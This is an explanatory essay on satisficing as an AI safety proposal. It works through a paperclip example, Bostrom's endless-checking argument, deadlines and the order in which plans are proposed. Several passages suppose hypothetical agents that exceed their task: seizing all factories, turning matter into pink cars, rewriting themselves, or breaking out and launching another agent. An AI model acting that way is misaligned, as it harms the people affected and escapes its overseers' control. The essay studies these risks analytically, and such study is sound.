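# Which acceptable plan does a satisficing agent choose?

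## What does a satisficing threshold decide, and what does it leave open?

Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough by some fixed standard, instead of looking for the best one. The social scientist Herbert Simon coined the word from "satisfy" and "suffice" to describe how people and firms actually choose. AI safety researchers later took up the idea, hoping that an artificial agent that accepts "good enough" would be less dangerous than one that always seeks more.

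In this literature, an agent chooses among *plans*, the courses of action open to it. A plan can have several possible *outcomes*, each with some probability if the agent carries out the plan. The agent scores each outcome with a number, its *utility*, which may leave out things that people care about. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, so a plan with an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. A *maximiser* chooses a plan with the highest expected utility. A *satisficer* accepts any plan that meets a fixed threshold, and the available plans that meet it make up the *acceptable set*.

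### Simon's reason for a threshold

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon traced the idea to his field study in Milwaukee in 1934–5. The school board and the public works department ran the city's playgrounds together, and they kept disagreeing about how much to spend on physical upkeep and how much on supervising the children. According to his economics books, the managers should balance the marginal returns on the two. They couldn't do this because nobody had a measurable relation between dollars and recreation, and the two sides had incompatible ideas of what a playground was for. Cases like this supplied the central theme of his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947).

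Simon gave the formal version in 1955. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* first sets out what the classical theory requires of a chooser: a set of alternatives, a set of possible outcomes, a pay-off for each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each alternative. One classical rule then picks the alternative with the highest expected pay-off. Simon objected that there is no evidence that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a much cruder pay-off, in which an outcome is either satisfactory or not, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is enough. A chess player can look for a move that leads to a clearly won position rather than for the best move. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10^24 legal variations,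 and his procedure cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100. The word "satisficing" followed in a companion paper in 1956.

For Simon, then, the threshold saves calculation. He addressed the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both are very satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The philosopher David Schmidtz later raised the same objection in *Rationality within Reason* (1992). When all the options are available at once and already ranked, he found it hard to see the point of picking a worse one merely because it is satisfactory.

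### Why the idea appealed to people worried about maximisers

AI safety researchers answer Schmidtz mainly by doubting that the ranking is right, not by appealing to saved effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, gave a standard illustration in *New paper* (2015), which announced work by its researcher Jessica Taylor. In it, a maximiser has the task of winning money on the stock market, and its utility function contains nothing about market crashes. If the most profitable plan would cause a crash as a side effect, the agent has no reason to avoid the crash. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same concern about "hard optimizers" among learning systems, and adds a milder case in which several agents gather a shared resource. Ideally, each agent would stop when it has what it needs, but a reward that always rises with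 the amount collected gives it no reason to.

A satisficer looks like the natural remedy for the dangers of strong optimisation. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described its appeal in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), before he turned against the design. A maximiser, he wrote, tries to squeeze every drop of utility out of the universe, while a satisficer is content at a certain level. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) still lists satisficing as a possible partial solution. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) suggests that agents which do not maximise utility could be easier to correct once people notice that they have specified their values wrongly, since a maximiser might try to get round the correction. Its example is Taylor's quantiliser, which draws a plan at random from the better end of a range that people trust.

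*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists weaker optimisation as an available method but considers it unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because an agent that optimises less strongly would plan and act less well in general. For a satisficer, it is also unclear whether the threshold makes the agent safer in the first place.

### Six ways to make nine paperclips

In Armstrong's example, an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is 9. The agent is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose the task is to make at least 9 paperclips, utility is still the number of clips, and the agent has six plans to choose from. Each plan either works and yields the number of clips in the table, or fails and yields none.

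| Plan | What the agent does | Clips if it works | Probability that it works | Expected utility | Resources used |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | Runs a new press | 10 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 2 |
| B | Runs a new press and checks the result | 10 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 4 |
| C | Buys a raffle ticket | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| D | Seizes all factories | 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| E | Runs an old press | 9 | 0.96 | 8.64 | 1 |
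| F | Does nothing | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives resources in arbitrary units. The agent's utility depends only on the number of clips, so this column does not affect it. People who live near the factories, however, would care a great deal about the difference between 2 and 1,000,000.

Three formal rules express the idea of "good enough":

- **Expected-utility rule:** a plan is acceptable if its expected utility is at least t, here t = 9.
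- **Probability rule:** a plan is acceptable if its probability of success (at least 9 clips) is at least p, here p = 0.95.
- **First-found rule:** the agent examines plans one at a time and takes the first acceptable one, by either test.

The expected-utility rule and the probability rule each accept four of the six plans. The two sets differ, but both include plan D.

### From a set to a plan

Write X for the set of available plans and EU(x) for the expected utility of a plan x. The expected-utility rule then produces the acceptable set

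S(t) = { x in X : EU(x) ≥ t }.

S(t) is a set of plans, so to choose one the agent needs a *selection rule*, which takes the acceptable set and returns a single member, perhaps using a random draw. Neither the utility function nor the threshold fixes this rule. Two agents can both fully meet the definition of a satisficer and agree on the utility of every outcome, on every probability and on t = 9, yet one runs a new press while the other seizes the factories.

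The probability rule also returns a set of plans, so it doesn't determine which one the agent chooses either. The first-found rule returns one plan, but only because it includes a selection rule based on the order in which the agent happens to consider plans.

Simon knew about the gap and added supplementary rules to fill it. He also compared satisficing to linear programming, a branch of mathematics that deals with planning under limits. There, checking that a programme is *feasible*, meaning that it stays within the given limits on labour or steel, is a separate task from finding the *optimal* programme among the feasible ones. Simon pointed out that a minimum pay-off is one more limit. A satisficer therefore checks for feasibility without looking for the optimum, which usually leaves a great many programmes to choose from.

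A reader commenting on Armstrong's 2011 post asked about a satisficer, "What happens when it has two ways of satisfying its goals?" Another reader replied that a maximiser has the same problem. Two plans can indeed share the highest expected utility, and then "choose the best" does not single one out either. The answer in the thread was that exact ties between the best plans are rare in the real world, whereas a satisficer will meet the problem all the time.

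The table shows this. No two of the six plans have the same expected utility, so a maximiser must choose D. If a seventh plan tied with D at 999,000, even the smallest change in either plan's odds would break the tie. The satisficer's indifference survives much larger changes. Plan A's chance of working could drop from 96% to 90%, and A would still be acceptable at t = 9, along with B, C and D. Better probability estimates would not help the satisficer decide unless they moved a plan's expected utility across the threshold.

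The contrast is less clean than the thread suggests, because ties between maximal plans are rare only if the plans differ in something that affects utility. Seizing the factories and painting them green gives exactly as many clips as seizing them and painting them blue. A comment under a later post of Armstrong's, *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), gives the geometric example of maximising the size of the shadow that a ten-dimensional object casts on a flat plane. There may be plenty of room to move in the other dimensions without changing the shadow. So a maximiser is also free in every respect that its utility function leaves out. A satisficer has that freedom too, and it can also choose between acceptable plans that differ in utility. We can predict that the clip maximiser will take the factories, though not what colour it will paint them, but for the satisficer we can't predict either.

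Changing the threshold t doesn't solve the problem either, because any non-empty acceptable set contains the plan a maximiser would choose, which here is D. Raising t removes the lowest-scoring plans first. Plan A drops out at t = 9.7, and only D remains at t = 11. Lowering t adds plans but never removes D.

### The missing "minimum"

As Armstrong noted, the standard definition of a satisficer contains only a utility function and a threshold. The threshold "at least 9" sets a lower limit on clips, but no upper limit on them and no limit on resources, effort or disturbance. Most people picture something different, which Armstrong described in 2015: an agent that makes the least effort needed to reach its goal, disturbs the outside world no more than it must, and would rather leave the goal alone than make a mess. Someone with that picture in mind would expect the agent to choose some kind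 of press from the table.

Schmidtz had drawn a related distinction for people. Satisficing concerns how one pursues an end, and moderation concerns how much one wants, so a satisficer can have wildly immoderate ideas of what is satisfactory. His example was someone whose goal in life is to be a millionaire by thirty. In the paperclip case, the means are immoderate even though the standard, nine clips, is modest, because a modest standard does not rule out immoderate means.

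The common picture probably seems natural because it is roughly right about human beings. Searching takes effort and we have other things to do, so we tend to stop early. In Schmidtz's account, a person settles for a satisfactory house because house-hunting competes with the rest of life, and people limit their narrower pursuits so that these don't ruin the larger plans they belong to. If a house-hunter finds two acceptable houses but could get one only by defrauding a widow, his other values lead him to choose the other at once. Those values provide a selection rule from outside the search for a house, and an observer can easily mistake that rule for part of satisficing. An agent whose utility function only counts paperclips has no other values to help it choose among acceptable plans.

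Effort is no more reliable as a safeguard. One commenter on Armstrong's post noticed a tacit assumption in these discussions that interfering with the outside world is hard work. If "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" take almost the same effort, the satisficer may well carry out whichever its search finds first. Even a huge difference in effort, as between A and D, doesn't affect whether a plan is acceptable.

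In many settings, none of this does any harm. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) observes that engineers often want a design that meets a specification and may be indifferent among all the designs that do. The paper cites robots that adapt to damage, such as a failed actuator, by trying out ways of controlling themselves until one performs above a set level. It hardly matters to the engineers which one the robot finds, because the options are all ways for one robot to control its own body and the specification includes nearly everything the engineers care about. In the stock-market case, the people involved much prefer a profit without a crash to a profit with one, and only the agent's utility function treats the two alike.

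*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) recommends satisficing as the basis for software agents that must answer for failures, sensibly reasoning that a merely suboptimal result is not a failure. It also warns that real tasks have several criteria, such as timeliness, resource use, safety and quality, and that the agent must work out how to combine them into one standard and how to weigh them when they conflict. A fuller specification could cap resource use at 5 units, which would rule out plan D, but the threshold of nine clips would contribute nothing to that exclusion.

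## Which plans pass an expected-utility test, and which pass a probability test?

With t = 9, the expected-utility rule accepts plans A, B, C and D. With p = 0.95, the probability rule accepts A, B, D and E. The rules differ only on the raffle ticket (C) and the old press (E).

The raffle ticket produces nothing 99 times out of 100, but it passes the expected-utility rule because the remaining case brings 1,000 clips, for an average of 10. The old press makes exactly the nine clips the task requires 96% of the time, so anyone who needs nine paperclips by this evening would use it. The expected-utility rule rejects it because its average is 8.64, which is below 9.

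### How reliable must a plan be?

Each plan in the table yields either n clips or none, so its expected utility is n times its probability of working. To reach an expected utility of 9, a plan must work with a probability of at least 9/n. To pass the probability rule, a plan that yields at least 9 clips when it works must work with a probability of at least 0.95, however large n is.

| Clips if the plan works | Probability needed under the expected-utility rule | Probability needed under the probability rule |
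|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.95 |

Under the expected-utility rule, the more clips a plan would make, the less reliable it has to be. Plan D would pass with only nine chances in a million of working, while a plan that makes exactly nine clips passes only if it is certain to work.

The probability rule avoids this, but it ignores how close a plan comes to the goal and how bad a failure is. A plan that is certain to make eight clips scores zero, the same as doing nothing. Suppose that running the new press carries a 4% risk of a fire that destroys 1,000 clips already in stock, and that the agent's utility function counts those clips as a loss. The average is then 0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 1,000 = −30.4, so the expected-utility rule rejects the plan. The probability rule accepts it because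 its probability of success is still 96%. Neither rule is safer in every case, but the expected-utility rule at least counts the harms that the utility function includes.

Which test is appropriate also depends on how often the agent will act. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* defines both tests for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options and has to learn their rewards by trying them. Under the first, an option is satisfying if its average reward reaches a threshold. Under the second, an option is satisfying if it delivers a large enough reward often enough, with one threshold for size and another for frequency. The paper's example for the average is an animal that needs a minimum amount of food each day and makes many small foraging decisions to get it. Good and bad finds even out, so the animal can go by the average. When every decision has to succeed on its own, the average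 is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect how widely the rewards vary.

The raffle ticket fits this account. A single ticket is an unreliable way to get paperclips, but an agent that could enter 300 separate raffles would have about a 95% chance of winning at least one.

The paper proves an exact relation between the two tests for rewards that follow a bell curve. An option's probability of success depends only on how many standard deviations its average lies above the required amount. The standard deviation measures how far results typically stray from the average. Suppose the agent needs 9 clips and has two options that both average 10. The option with a standard deviation of 1 clip succeeds about 84% of the time, while the one with a standard deviation of 5 clips succeeds only about 58% of the time. Both score the same on the expected-utility test. When all options have the same spread,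 the two tests rank them in the same order, so the choice between tests hardly matters. The paperclip plans don't follow bell curves, but their spreads do differ. The standard deviation is about 2 clips for plan A and about 100 for the raffle ticket.

### Success as a utility of 1

Mathematically, the probability rule is the expected-utility rule with a different utility function. Let V be 1 if the agent ends up with at least 9 clips, and 0 otherwise. Writing E for expected value and P for probability,

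E[V] = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success).

A plan therefore has a 95% chance of success exactly when its expected V is 0.95. The rules accept different plans because the first averages clips and the second averages successes.

Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility-Probability Duality*, connect this two-valued utility with Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. They note that executives who set managers a fixed performance target are in effect asking them to act on such a utility function. A manager rewarded only for meeting the target will try to make that as likely as possible, which often leads to choices that are not best for the executive.

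They also show how to translate in the other direction, from an expected utility to a probability. If a utility function rises steadily from 0 to 1 and a gamble's possible results are spread over a continuous range, the gamble's expected utility equals the chance of beating some target. In one of their examples, a cautious person faces a prize between $0 and $200, with $100 the most likely amount. The expected utility is about 0.9, which is also the chance of winning more than about $45. A different gamble would have a different target. So we can read an expected-utility threshold as a required chance of beating a target only if we let the target change from plan to plan, whereas the probability rule fixes it at nine clips.

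An agent that adopts V can look for the plan with the highest expected V, or it can accept any plan whose expected V is high enough. A comment under Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* conflated the two when it introduced V and concluded that a satisficer is exactly equivalent to an agent that maximises expected V.

Another case in the same thread shows why that is wrong. One option offers a 90% chance of an unimaginably large number of paperclips and a 10% chance of none. The other offers 20 paperclips for certain. An agent that maximises clips takes the gamble, and an agent that maximises V takes the 20 clips, because 100% is higher than 90%. A satisficer that uses the expected-utility rule with a threshold of 9 accepts both, so it needs its selection rule to choose between them. Under the probability rule, only the 20 clips pass if p is 0.95, and both options pass if p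 is 0.9.

### Two places to put the cap

Another commenter on that post made a closely related point with two formulas. If U is the number of paperclips, Armstrong's satisficer seems to have the utility min(E[U], 9), which caps the average number of clips at 9. The commenter found it more intuitive to use E[min(U, 9)], which caps the number of clips in each outcome at 9 before taking the average.

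The commenter's gamble shows the difference. A plan has a 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, and otherwise makes none. It makes 10 clips on average, so min(E[U], 9) gives it the full score of 9. If the cap is applied to each outcome before averaging, the prize counts as only 9 clips, and the score is 9 × 10^-100, which is practically zero. The raffle ticket is a less extreme version of the same gamble.

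Here are the scores of the six plans under both formulas:

| Plan | min(E[U], 9) | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: new press | 9 | 8.64 |
| B: new press with a check | 9 | 8.91 |
| C: raffle ticket | 9 | 0.09 |
| D: all factories | 9 | 8.991 |
| E: old press | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| F: nothing | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises min(E[U], 9) finds A, B, C and D tied at 9. These are the same four plans that the expected-utility rule accepts with t = 9, and the two approaches agree whenever at least one plan reaches the threshold. If none does, the maximiser chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, while the expected-utility rule accepts no plan.

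Capping each outcome rules out the raffle ticket, as the commenter wanted. But an agent that maximises E[min(U, 9)] prefers plan D to every other plan. Plan D scores 0.081 of a paperclip higher than plan B and uses 250,000 times the resources. The agent gains nothing from making more than nine clips, but it still seizes the factories because doing so makes nine clips slightly more certain.

A designer could instead put a threshold on the capped average. Of the six plans, A, B, D and E pass a threshold of 8.55 (95% of 9), and the same four pass the probability rule. The two rules can disagree on other plans, because the capped average gives partial credit for a near miss. A plan with a 60% chance of nine clips and a 40% chance of eight would have a capped average of 8.6 and pass, although it succeeds only 60% of the time.

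In the thread, one critic argued that whatever satisfies an agent belongs inside its utility function, so that utility stops rising at nine clips. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that the rest of the dispute was about words. I think he was right about the classification, but the difference between the two designs has practical consequences. An agent that maximises a bounded utility always has a reason to prefer a 99.9% chance of reaching nine clips to a 99% chance, whereas a satisficer has none once both are above its threshold.

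### Why a capped goal can lead to endless checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described both designs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and expected trouble from each. In the first, the satisficing lies in the goal. His example is an AI that manages a paperclip factory. If its goal is to make as many clips as possible, it can always use more matter and energy. If its goal is to make at least a million, it still keeps going after the millionth clip in case it has miscounted, because a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed. If the goal is exactly a million, extra clips would spoil the result, so the agent instead counts the clips repeatedly and inspects each one for defects. It might then build vast amounts of computing hardware to look for mistakes in its own reasoning, in case it imagined the whole production run.

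Bostrom's satisficing version of the goal is to make between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. This wide target is easier to hit, but the agent still maximises the probability of hitting it, and that probability never quite reaches 1. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent whose goal is ten paperclips. Becoming slightly surer that the ten exist is always worth more to the agent than stopping.

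The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. Someone asks an AI to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. An AI that maximizes expected utility still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it slightly more probable that at least one car is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility. More generally, according to the entry, if for every prospect there is a better one that takes a tiny amount of extra energy, the agent will use up all the energy there is.

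The checking doesn't stop by itself because every recount still raises the probability of success a little. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt about its clips, and each recount, with any repairs it leads to, removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first recount raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. If each recount also lowered the agent's utility by 0.001, it would recount once and stop. Without that loss, it has no reason to stop. People have a reason to stop because checking takes them away from the rest of their lives. Several capped goals would not reliably give the agent such a reason, since it could go on checking all of them.

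*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* proves a similar result for agents that learn by trial. An agent that must be certain an option is satisfying never stops exploring, because certainty is unattainable in finite time, while an agent that accepts a chosen level of confidence settles on a set of options after a finite number of trials. Even endless exploration can involve relatively few trials of unsatisfactory options. The minimum number of times the agent must try such an option grows with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in running time adds only about the same number of further trials. Endless checking therefore need not be vast in scale. To conclude that it would be, Bostrom's argument also requires an agent that can easily obtain resources and finds that using more of them raises its chances.

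This further condition may not hold. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested that an agent with modest aims might not try to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke opposition and could fail. Similarly, if resistance reduced plan D's chance of working from 99.9% to 98%, an agent that maximises the capped goal would choose plan B. Bostrom allowed that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or with rivals of similar power, may not find expansion worthwhile. His scenario concerns an agent that nobody can stop. The capped goal is less dangerous in weaker agents, but the protection then comes from other people's ability to resist.

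### What a deadline adds

According to a recent argument, capped goals avoid endless checking if they are limited in time as well as in scale. The argument starts from an example by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in which an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. The agent has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because either would delay the milk. But after the delivery, it could convert the Earth into computers to make sure that the milk had arrived.

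A fixed period deals with this better. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, the agent has either succeeded or failed by the end of that time. Checking is useful to a maximiser only because it may find a mistake that the agent can still fix, so it has no use after the deadline. *Superintelligence 12* makes the more cautious claim that short time horizons, and goals that need few resources, should make investment in infrastructure less valuable than doing the task directly.

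The argument also applies to recurring goals, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. Seizing the Earth's resources to recount this year's clips might provoke human resistance or set off a geological disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, a remaining error in the count would be less likely than either of these dangers.

The argument is stronger for a single deadline than for a recurring goal. Even with a single deadline, anything that raises the chance of success before then is still worth doing, and a fast, capable agent might do a lot in ten minutes. An agent with a recurring goal also has to plan for next year. If people might interfere with production, the agent has a reason not to provoke them, but it could equally have a reason to make sure they can't interfere. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely the agent is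 to succeed in a confrontation, and the argument relies on the risk being large enough to deter it.

Deadlines mainly help satisficing agents that maximise a capped goal. An agent with a 95% threshold on its plans has no need to check endlessly even without a deadline, so a deadline helps it only when extreme plans are slow. If seizing all the factories takes a year and only clips made today count, plan D fails both the expected-utility rule and the probability rule.

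### A threshold on plans permits restraint without requiring it

Bostrom's other design keeps the same goal but changes how the agent chooses. The agent stops searching as soon as it finds a plan it judges more than, say, 95% likely to succeed. In this report's terms, this combines the probability rule with the first-found rule. The agent no longer acts to reduce the remaining 5% of doubt. Plan A, at 96%, is therefore good enough without a recount, and the old press is good enough too.

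Arbital discusses the same repair for the pink car. If the AI may carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can paint the car and stop. But a policy with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets this threshold, and it may be the one that turns galaxies into pink cars. The threshold removes the pressure towards such a policy but does not rule it out. Bostrom similarly objected that nothing guarantees the agent will settle on a plan people find sensible, since the most extreme plan could be the first it thinks of.

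The two designs are not equally bad. With the six plans, an agent that maximises the capped goal is certain to choose D, while an agent with the 95% threshold might choose A, B, D or E. Plans A, B and E are harmless ways of running a press. How much safer this makes the threshold agent depends on how it chooses among the acceptable plans.

Armstrong gave an example in 2015 that shows how varied the acceptable set can be. A satisficing agent has a threshold of 0.5, and within the next minute it can press a button that creates one paperclip. Armstrong deliberately gave it a strange utility function, which grows with the square of the number of clips up to 10^100, then adds an exponential bonus, and far beyond that starts to depend on human frowns. The agent can ignore these complications and just press the button, because one clip is worth 1, which already exceeds the threshold.

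Many other plans also get the button pressed and so meet the threshold. The agent could rewrite itself into a machine that does nothing but press buttons, or into a maximiser of almost anything. It could break out and send another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to invent creative ways of pressing the button, and use the best one. Armstrong concluded that designers who want the agent to do the minimum required have to build that in deliberately.

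In Armstrong's example, the agent has no reason to bother with cream cheese, which earns it no paperclips, and Armstrong was not predicting that it would. But the rule gives it no reason to refrain either. If the cream cheese reduced the expected number of paperclips by even a fraction of a clip, a maximiser would drop it, while a satisficer could keep it as long as the expected utility stayed above 0.5. Whether a real system would do anything like this depends on how it comes up with plans.

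Seizing all the factories at least produces more paperclips, but the cream cheese contributes nothing to the goal. Any activity that leaves the probabilities of the different numbers of clips unchanged can be added to an acceptable plan without changing the result of either test. Painting the seized factories a particular colour is one such activity, and making the cream cheese is another, with far larger consequences.

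### Why plan D passes both tests

Requiring a plan to pass both tests would exclude the raffle ticket and the old press, and leave A, B and D. Like raising t, raising p doesn't remove D. At p = 0.995, A, B and E fail the probability test and only D passes. A designer who responds to an unreliable agent by demanding more reliability could leave it with no acceptable plan except seizing the factories.

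D is at least as likely as any other plan to reach any given level of output. For any number of clips from one to a million, D has a 99.9% chance of making at least that many, and no other plan has more than a 99% chance. Both rules judge a plan only by how many clips it might make and how probable each number is, and neither penalizes a plan for a higher chance of more clips. Any test with those two features that accepts one of the other plans must therefore also accept D, wherever its designer sets the thresholds.

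An upper limit on clips would exclude D, which makes a million paperclips, but it would still accept a plan that seizes all the factories to make ten clips and inspect them very thoroughly. To reject that plan too, the test needs a term for resources or harm, such as the cap of 5 units mentioned earlier.

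## What decides the choice when the agent takes the first acceptable plan?

The plan that an agent takes under the first-found rule depends on its *proposal order*, the order in which it considers plans. The agent may therefore never seize the factories, even though plan D passes both tests.

A comment under *Defining a limited satisficer* (another reader credits the comment to a user called Vaniver) states this formally. A satisficer has a function u that scores plans, a threshold u₀, and a sequence of proposed plans x₁, x₂, x₃, …. It takes the first plan x with u(x) ≥ u₀. Anyone who knows all three can work out which plan the agent will choose.

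Suppose two agents choose among the six paperclip plans, using expected utility as the score and a threshold of 9. The first considers them in the order F, E, A, D, B, C. It rejects doing nothing (F) and the old press (E), which scores 8.64, and then runs the new press (A). The second uses the order F, E, D, A, B, C. It rejects the same two plans and then seizes all the factories (D). Each agent examines three plans. Under the probability rule with p = 0.95, both would have stopped one step earlier, at the old press.

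Plans after the stopping point don't affect the choice. The first agent never evaluates plan D, so it would still run the new press even if D made a thousand times as many clips. Raising the threshold can change the choice, because the agent then rejects plans it would have taken. At t = 9.7, the first agent rejects plan A and moves on to D, the next plan in its sequence. If B had come before D, the same change would only have added a check to the press run.

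### When the most extreme plan comes first

Bostrom's objection to the agent with a 95% threshold concerns the order in which it considers plans. In his example, the first plan the AI thinks of is to do whatever makes success most probable. The AI correctly judges that this has more than a 95% chance of working, so it has no reason to look for another plan. It then uses as many resources as a maximiser would.

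An agent that begins with plans that are simple to describe could choose the best plan early and work out its details afterwards, even though finding the best plan usually takes the most searching. "Do whatever makes success most likely" is a short description, and the AI can tell that this plan is acceptable without knowing the details. If the old press alone offers a 96% chance of success, the most reliable plan offers at least as much.

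Bostrom gave no estimate of how likely such an order is. He warned only that plans that seem natural to people may not seem natural to a superintelligence. The philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the argument for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, did not know what to make of it. He wrote that outlandish possibilities might or might not become probable with an advanced AI. Settling this requires an assumption about how the agent comes up with plans.

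### Shuffled lists

The simplest assumption is that the agent has a complete list of plans and shuffles it, so that every order is equally likely. Suppose k of the plans are acceptable. The unacceptable ones only delay the agent, so what matters is which of the k acceptable plans comes before the others. By symmetry, each has the same chance:

P(agent takes x) = 1/k for every acceptable plan x.

Shuffling the plans and stopping at the first acceptable one therefore gives the same result as listing the whole acceptable set and drawing from it uniformly, but with less work. If k of the n plans are acceptable, the agent examines (n + 1)/(k + 1) plans on average, which is 1.4 for the paperclip plans. Under the expected-utility rule, the agent has a one in four chance of seizing the factories.

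That figure depends on how the list divides up the possibilities. If the list contained three versions of plan D, each with the factories painted a different colour, six plans would be acceptable. The chance of a seizure would then rise to one half, even though the agent would be no more inclined towards factories than before.

### Plans from a generator

Most agents have to think up plans rather than pick from a finished list, and some plans occur to them more readily than others. We can model this with a *generator* that proposes plan x with probability g(x), independently of its earlier proposals. Let the acceptable mass, m, be the total probability that the generator gives to acceptable plans.

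The agent takes x on its first proposal with probability g(x). It takes x on its second proposal if the first was unacceptable, which has probability (1 − m)g(x), and so on. Adding these up gives

P(agent takes x) = g(x) × [1 + (1 − m) + (1 − m)² + …] = g(x)/m.

This is the generator's own distribution, conditioned on the plan being acceptable. The agent needs 1/m proposals on average.

Suppose the generator proposes the old press (E) 60% of the time, doing nothing (F) 20%, the new press (A) 15%, the checked press (B) 4%, the raffle ticket (C) 0.9%, and the seizure of all factories (D) 0.1%. The expected-utility rule then gives these results:

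| Threshold t | Acceptable plans | Acceptable mass m | Average number of proposals | Chance that the agent takes D |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | A, B, C, D | 0.2 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 9.7 | B, C, D | 0.05 | 20 | 2% |
| 9.95 | C, D | 0.01 | 100 | 10% |
| 11 | D | 0.001 | 1,000 | 100% |

Two plans that both pass the threshold keep the relative odds the generator gave them. This generator proposes A 150 times as often as D, so at t = 9 the agent is 150 times as likely to take A. The threshold multiplies the probability of every acceptable plan by 1/m, which is also the average number of proposals. The longer the agent searches on average, the more the threshold raises the probability of the generator's rare acceptable plans.

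If the generator proposes acceptable plans with total probability m and extreme plans with total probability at most e, the agent chooses an extreme plan with probability at most e/m. This guarantee is useful to a designer when acceptable plans are common and the generator is known to propose few extreme ones. Sampling from plans that people would make is an attempt to provide such a generator.

Stopping at the first acceptable plan is also safer than maximising over the same proposals. An agent that draws 1,000 proposals from this generator and carries out the best will seize the factories if D appears at least once. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The agent that stops at the first plan above 9 seizes them 0.5% of the time. If an agent instead collected 1,000 proposals and picked at random among those that pass, its chance of taking D would also be 0.5%. Drawing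 many proposals therefore raises the risk only when the agent prefers higher scores.

All of this assumes that the proposals are independent, but Vaniver points out in a comment that each proposal could depend on how earlier ones scored. An agent that starts from doing nothing and makes small improvements might go from the old press to the new one and stop there. A planner that starts from the largest conceivable output and works backwards might propose plan D at once. Another commenter listed several ways to build a satisficer, such as stopping at 90% of the maximum or continuing only while searching takes little effort. The commenter observed that all of them run an optimisation algorithm with a different stopping condition, so they may share an optimiser's drawbacks. Whether they do depends on which plans the algorithm considers as it works towards higher scores.

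### Simon's adjusting threshold

Simon acknowledged in 1955 that his procedure guaranteed neither that a satisfactory alternative exists nor that there is only one. He noted that people often examine alternatives in sequence, and he got a single answer by assuming they choose the first satisfactory one. This rule has a precise meaning when someone sells a house, because the buyers arrive in a definite order. A chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking for another. Simon thought it would be very hard to predict which mate the player would find, because there was no theory of the order in which people examine alternatives.

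He also let the aspiration level, the threshold for a satisfactory alternative, change. It rises if a person finds satisfactory alternatives easily and falls if they are hard to find. Over a series of choices, these adjustments would tend to reduce the number of satisfactory alternatives to close to just one, and would ensure that there is at least one.

Near-uniqueness is convenient for people selling houses but dangerous in the paperclip case, because the one plan left is D. However, Simon's adjustment also lowers the threshold when search is difficult. With the generator above, a threshold of 11 requires about 1,000 proposals. If an agent found that difficult and settled at around 20 proposals per choice, its threshold would be about 9.7 and its chance of taking D about 2%. A faster agent might find 1,000 proposals easy and have no reason to lower its threshold, so the same rule becomes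 more dangerous as search gets faster.

Simon also described responding to failure by looking for new alternatives while keeping the standard fixed. He had given students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed and tried to invent others that depended less on chance. A paperclip agent that considers plan D first doesn't look for alternatives, because D already passes its test.

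### What an observer can tell without the order

*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) presents an economic theory of how order affects choice when people meet their options one after another, either on a physical list or as ideas that come to mind. One of its examples is Simon's satisficer, who takes the first option that is no worse than a threshold, or the last option on the list if none is good enough. If an artificial agent follows this rule and no plan meets the threshold, it takes whichever plan is listed last, whether that is doing nothing or buying a raffle ticket.

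"A Model of Choice from Lists" examines when choosing from a whole list gives the same result as splitting the list in two, choosing from each part, and then choosing between the two winners. It proves that this holds exactly when the chooser maximises some ranking and breaks ties by position, always taking either the first or the last of the tied options. Satisficing meets this condition because its ranking has only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and it takes the first satisfactory option. In this formal sense a satisficer is a maximiser, but its ranking is so coarse that position on the list largely determines which option it chooses.

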